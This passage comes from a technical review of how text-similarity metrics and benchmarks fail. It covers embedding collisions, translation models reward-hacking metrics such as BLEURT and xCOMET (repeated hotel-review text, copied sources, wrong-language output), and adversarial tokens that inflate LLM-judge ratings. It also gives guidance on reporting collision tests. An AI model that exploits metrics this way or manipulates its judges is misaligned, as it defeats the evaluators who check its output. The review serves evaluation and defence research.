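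$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose people rate five pairs 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a model gives them cosines of 0.96, 0.91, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.80. Only the second and third pairs have swapped places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The score of 0.80 for a completely dissimilar pair doesn't lower the correlation, because only the pair's rank counts.

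A few collisions barely affect the result either. Take 1,000 pairs that a model ranks perfectly and replace the $k$ least similar ones with collisions that score 0.99. Those $k$ pairs jump from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top, and every other pair drops $k$ places, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6k(n-k)}{n^2-1}.$$

One collision lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.994, and ten lower it to 0.941. Ordinary test sets contain no collisions, so the correlation wouldn't fall on them.

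Muennighoff and colleagues published the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) in 2023. It combines rank correlation with tests of other tasks, including search, clustering, classification and duplicate detection. A later version covers more than 250 languages. According to *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025), scores on such a fixed collection can overstate a model's quality because test items may leak into the training data and developers may train more heavily on the subjects the benchmark covers.

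### Two kinds of error

A similarity model can score texts with the same meaning too low or unrelated texts too high. Collisions are the second kind of error, but most recent benchmark work concerns the first.

Frank and Afli's benchmark, also called PTEB, rewrites the test texts each time someone runs it, so a model can't have memorised them. A language model, Gemma 3, paraphrases each text, and the new pairs keep the human ratings of the originals. Across nine English collections of rated pairs, five embedding models' correlations with the human ratings fell by an average of 3.90 points out of 100. The average drop was 2.72 points across seven kinds of English task and 1.21 points on multilingual data. Larger models were no more robust. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model lost 5.03 points on the rated pairs, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version lost 4.23.

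*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) extends the method to eight kinds of rewriting, which change a text's style, length or language. Frank and Afli tested 16 models on 32 datasets in 42 languages. Scores fell by 8.4 points on English data and by about 2 points on multilingual data. The English drop was 4.6 points without the translations, which are an unfair test of a model meant only for English.

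The rewriting also changed the models' ranking. Frank and Afli measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.555 on the English datasets, so on average about 22% of pairs swapped. NV-Embed-v2, which ranked first on the original texts, fell to fourth.

Some of these losses may come from the rewriting. If a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning, the old human rating no longer fits, and a model that scores the new pair accurately loses points. In a small check, people rated sentence pairs before and after paraphrasing. The two ratings differed by 0.65 on average on a five-point scale, and for 88% of pairs they were within one point. The paraphrases are good enough to show that models are sensitive to wording, but a drop of three or four points is only a rough measure of how sensitive.

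*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) comes closer to measuring the second kind of error. It compares five commercial embedding models with four older measures that count shared words or characters. One test makes superficial edits to a document by adding random capitals, deleting every tenth character or turning letters into digits. It also makes edits meant to change the document's meaning, such as shuffling the sentences or all the words. A good model should score the superficially edited version as closest to the original, then a summary, then the shuffled versions. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011 out of 1 on this test, and the best embedding model scored 0.319.

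These low scores partly reflect the debatable assumption that a short summary is closer to the original document than a copy with its sentences shuffled. The shuffled copy still contains everything in the original, so a reader might well find it closer than the summary. Shuffling all the words better tests whether a model detects incoherence, but the combined score doesn't separate the results for the two kinds of shuffling.

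Another SAGE test inserts filler text (the mock Latin "Lorem ipsum") or removes part of the document. If the inserted or removed part is a proportion $p$ of the original length, Goel and colleagues expect the similarity to be

$$1 - \frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{1}{1+p},$$

and they score each model by how close it comes. Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number in either, got 0.905, ahead of 0.794 for the best embedding models. But the formula favours it. If a document has 200 distinct words and the filler adds 100 new ones, Jaccard similarity is $200/300$, exactly the $1/(1+0.5)$ that the formula requires. The result is therefore weak evidence that counting words captures meaning better than embeddings do.

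The table compares the benchmarks. None of them searches for collisions.

| Benchmark | Changes to the texts | Error tested | Search for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB | None | Both, on ordinary text | No |
| PTEB | Paraphrasing | Same meaning scored apart | No |
| HTEB | New style, length or language | Same meaning scored apart | No |
| SAGE | Typing noise, shuffling, filler, deletion | Both, with fixed edits | No |

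*Sentence Smith* tests models on sentences that differ in meaning from their sources but share their topic. A model could do well on all five benchmarks and still give a similarity score of 0.97 to an unrelated string that a gradient search would find in an hour.

### Scores that grade translations

Developers also use similarity scores to grade the output of other systems. A neural translation metric, for example, compares a machine's translation with a human one. If developers train the translation system to raise that score, the training favors any translation that gets a high score, including bad ones that the metric scores too high.

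Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this effect to test metrics. They first trained translation models in the ordinary way and then trained them further with minimum risk training, which reduces

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x)\, \Delta(\hat y, y).$$

Here $x$ is a source sentence, $y$ is the human translation, and $\Delta$ is a penalty that shrinks as the metric's score for the candidate $\hat y$ rises. The model generates 12 candidates for each sentence and learns to make the high-scoring ones more probable.

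An English-to-German translation model trained to score well on the neural metric BLEURT produced one of two nearly identical German passages, praising a hotel's location and staff, for more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT gave one of these passages 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its score on BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, fell to zero. Another neural metric, BARTScore, gave high scores to a model that wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

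Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data and suggest that BLEURT learned to tolerate such sentences because it was trained on related data. The failure also depended on the language. When the models translated into English, training on BLEURT improved their scores on several other metrics. Adding a word-level constraint, for example by combining metrics, made the training more robust.

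COMET stayed fairly stable in these experiments, but Deguchi and colleagues later found a single string that fooled it. They searched for the string directly, while minimum risk training can reward only texts that a translation model already generates. A metric's stability under one kind of search is therefore poor evidence that it would be stable under another.

### Scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning now puts similar pressure on newer metrics. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) trained language models to translate using metrics that compare the translation with the source sentence, so it needed no human translations. When an English sentence was supposed to be translated into Chinese, xCOMET gave a Korean translation 97.90 out of 100, and MetricX also scored it near the top of its scale. In some languages, training on these metrics led the model to copy the source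 sentence, which can earn a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues fixed this with a series of checks. They first rewarded translations whose words could be matched with words in the source. That still allowed translations into the wrong language, so they gave the lowest possible reward to any output that a language detector rejected. The detector missed sentences that mixed two languages, so they added a program to find and remove the foreign parts. With the full reward, their model outperformed a strong open model of the same size across 1,414 language directions.

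A copied source sentence has the right meaning in the wrong language, so it isn't a semantic collision. The same goes for most failures of similarity scores as rewards:

- In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned rewards when its critiques resembled those written by people. It learned to write far too many critiques. Under a different formula that also penalised irrelevant ones, it learned to repeat the same critique.
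- *DP-RFT* (2026) describes training a model to write synthetic medical text. Rewarding only the similarity of embeddings brought the text closer to the real collection but made it notably less useful for later tasks.
- *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) covers models that reconstruct a text from a language model's internal representations. Training on BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly reduced how much of the original information survived. Training on questions about the content preserved more information, even though BERTScore fell.

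*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compared ways of scoring the similarity of two instructions for use as a reward, and got better results from word overlap than from embeddings. It gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings but are different places.

Metrics and reward models are closely related. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters on a benchmark for reward models. It roughly matched the two leading models on German and beat them on Chinese. A metric that agrees well with human preferences on a fixed set of translations is attractive as a reward, but results on that set can't show what happens once a model learns to exploit the metric during training.

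### Summaries, captions and rewritten texts

Similarity scores are a weak way to grade summaries even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Goel and colleagues checked how often the summary scored as more similar to the source was also the one people preferred. This happened 71.4% of the time with the best embedding model and 61.1% of the time with a measure that counts character edits. Guessing would give about 50%.

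Improving a caption metric can also inadvertently create hubs like the one that fooled CLIPScore. *SPECS* (2025) reports that training a metric to reward specific details produced caption embeddings that were too similar to many images, which worsened image search. *MINER* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts from each score the average similarity of the caption and of the image to their nearest neighbours. This lowers a hub's scores more than an ordinary caption's because a hub has many close neighbours.

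A search can also exploit the check that a rewritten message has kept its meaning. Sultana and colleagues used a language model for this check. If a rewrite failed, their program received that feedback and tried again for up to eight rounds, so it was also searching for texts that would pass. Some rewritten fake-news statements contained invented scenarios and still got high similarity scores. A success rate based on such a check may therefore include texts whose meaning has changed.

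A language model used as the judge is also vulnerable, because attackers can search for text that raises its ratings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a test on answers that a standard benchmark labels as worse. Inserting adversarial tokens raised the judge's average rating from 2.68 to 4.16 out of 5, and the share of ratings of 4 or higher from 37.7% to 80.9%. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 15 attacks and eight defences and found that several attacks worked consistently across tasks and models. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), perplexity filtering and one other defence each missed at least 70% of the texts from a gradient-based attack.

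### Comparing scores across models

Raw cosines can't be compared across models. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, toxic messages without triggers averaged 0.016 on MiniLM, where scores varied between queries by about 0.062, and 0.685 on E5, where they varied by about 0.021. A cosine of 0.70 between unrelated texts would therefore be alarming on MiniLM, where it exceeds the average by 11 times the usual variation, but normal on E5, where it exceeds the average by less than the usual variation.

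An attack can have a higher average cosine on one model than another attack has on a different model, yet be less successful. Adding the query to the message gave a higher average on E5 (0.881) than GASLITE reached on Arctic (0.832), but it ranked the message first for only 27% of the queries, while GASLITE did so for all of them. On ImageBind, which embeds images and text together, correct captions have an average cosine of only 0.311 with their images. An image hub built by Zhang and colleagues averaged 0.392 with captions in general, beating many correct matches.

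If a report gives only the cosine similarity of its collisions, readers can't tell whether those scores are unusual or whether a real system would accept the pairs. To judge that, they also need the same model's scores for random pairs and true paraphrases.

### What a collision test should report

In a sound test, the tester sets the threshold before searching for collisions, using natural pairs from the intended application. The tester might choose the score that accepts 95% of true paraphrases and report how many random pairs also pass. A tester who chose the threshold after seeing the collisions could get almost any success rate. If the test uses rankings, the tester chooses the collection of competing texts in advance and uses all of it, because the top places are easier to reach in a small sample.

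The test also needs a judgement of unrelatedness that doesn't come from the model under attack. A second neural metric may not be independent enough. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) shows that choosing translations with one metric distorts the scores of related metrics too, and Yan and colleagues found especially strong correlations between metrics built from the same pretrained model. A large language model is a better candidate, but its judgements need checking on the kind of text used in the test. The judges that Frank and Afli considered for PTEB had correlations of 0.80 to 0.83 with human ratings on ordinary pairs, but the average fell to 0.64 on texts of 20 words or more.

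People are the most direct judges, but their ratings can be unreliable. For HTEB, Frank and Afli found signs that some crowd workers had used AI to produce their ratings, and where possible they recruited people whose work they could assess. Raters should see collisions mixed with random pairs and true paraphrases, without knowing which is which. The main result should be the share of targets for which the search found an unrelated text that passed the threshold. If 90% of targets have a text above the threshold but raters call only 60% of those texts unrelated, the collision rate is 54%.

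An attack's success rate also depends on what the attacker could see and how long the search ran. An evaluation should state whether the attacker had gradients, scores or only a ranking, and how many strings the search tested for each target. It should also give results for several search lengths, to show whether success was still rising when the search stopped. When an attack targets a topic, the test should use queries that the attacker didn't use, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's did, because otherwise the attack may work only on the queries it was fitted to.

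Failing to find a collision is weaker evidence than finding one. A search that can succeed on 5.8% of all targets will still find no collisions for 50 randomly chosen targets about one time in 20, because $0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$. This calculation applies only to the search that was run. A stronger search might succeed on every target, as GASLITE did on E5, where an older attack had mostly failed.

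If the system has a defence, the attacker in the test should know about it and adapt the search to get around it. The test should also record how many legitimate texts the defence rejects and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs.

The test needs to cover several model families because vulnerability varies widely between them. Many earlier studies attacked Contriever, which Ben-Tov and Sharif found to be unusually easy to fool, so those results are weak evidence about search models in general. A good selection would include models that use cosine, models that use the dot product, and embedding models built from large language models. If collisions transfer between models, the test should report results for every pair of models instead of one favourable combination.

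Evaluations should report the worst result alongside the average. For its search test, SAGE divides each model's performance on altered documents by its performance on the originals, then takes the harmonic mean over 18 kinds of alteration. The harmonic mean gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does, but if a model kept 90% of its performance under 17 alterations and 10% under the last, it would still be 62%. An attacker who could choose the alteration would choose the last one, reducing the model to 10% of its original performance.
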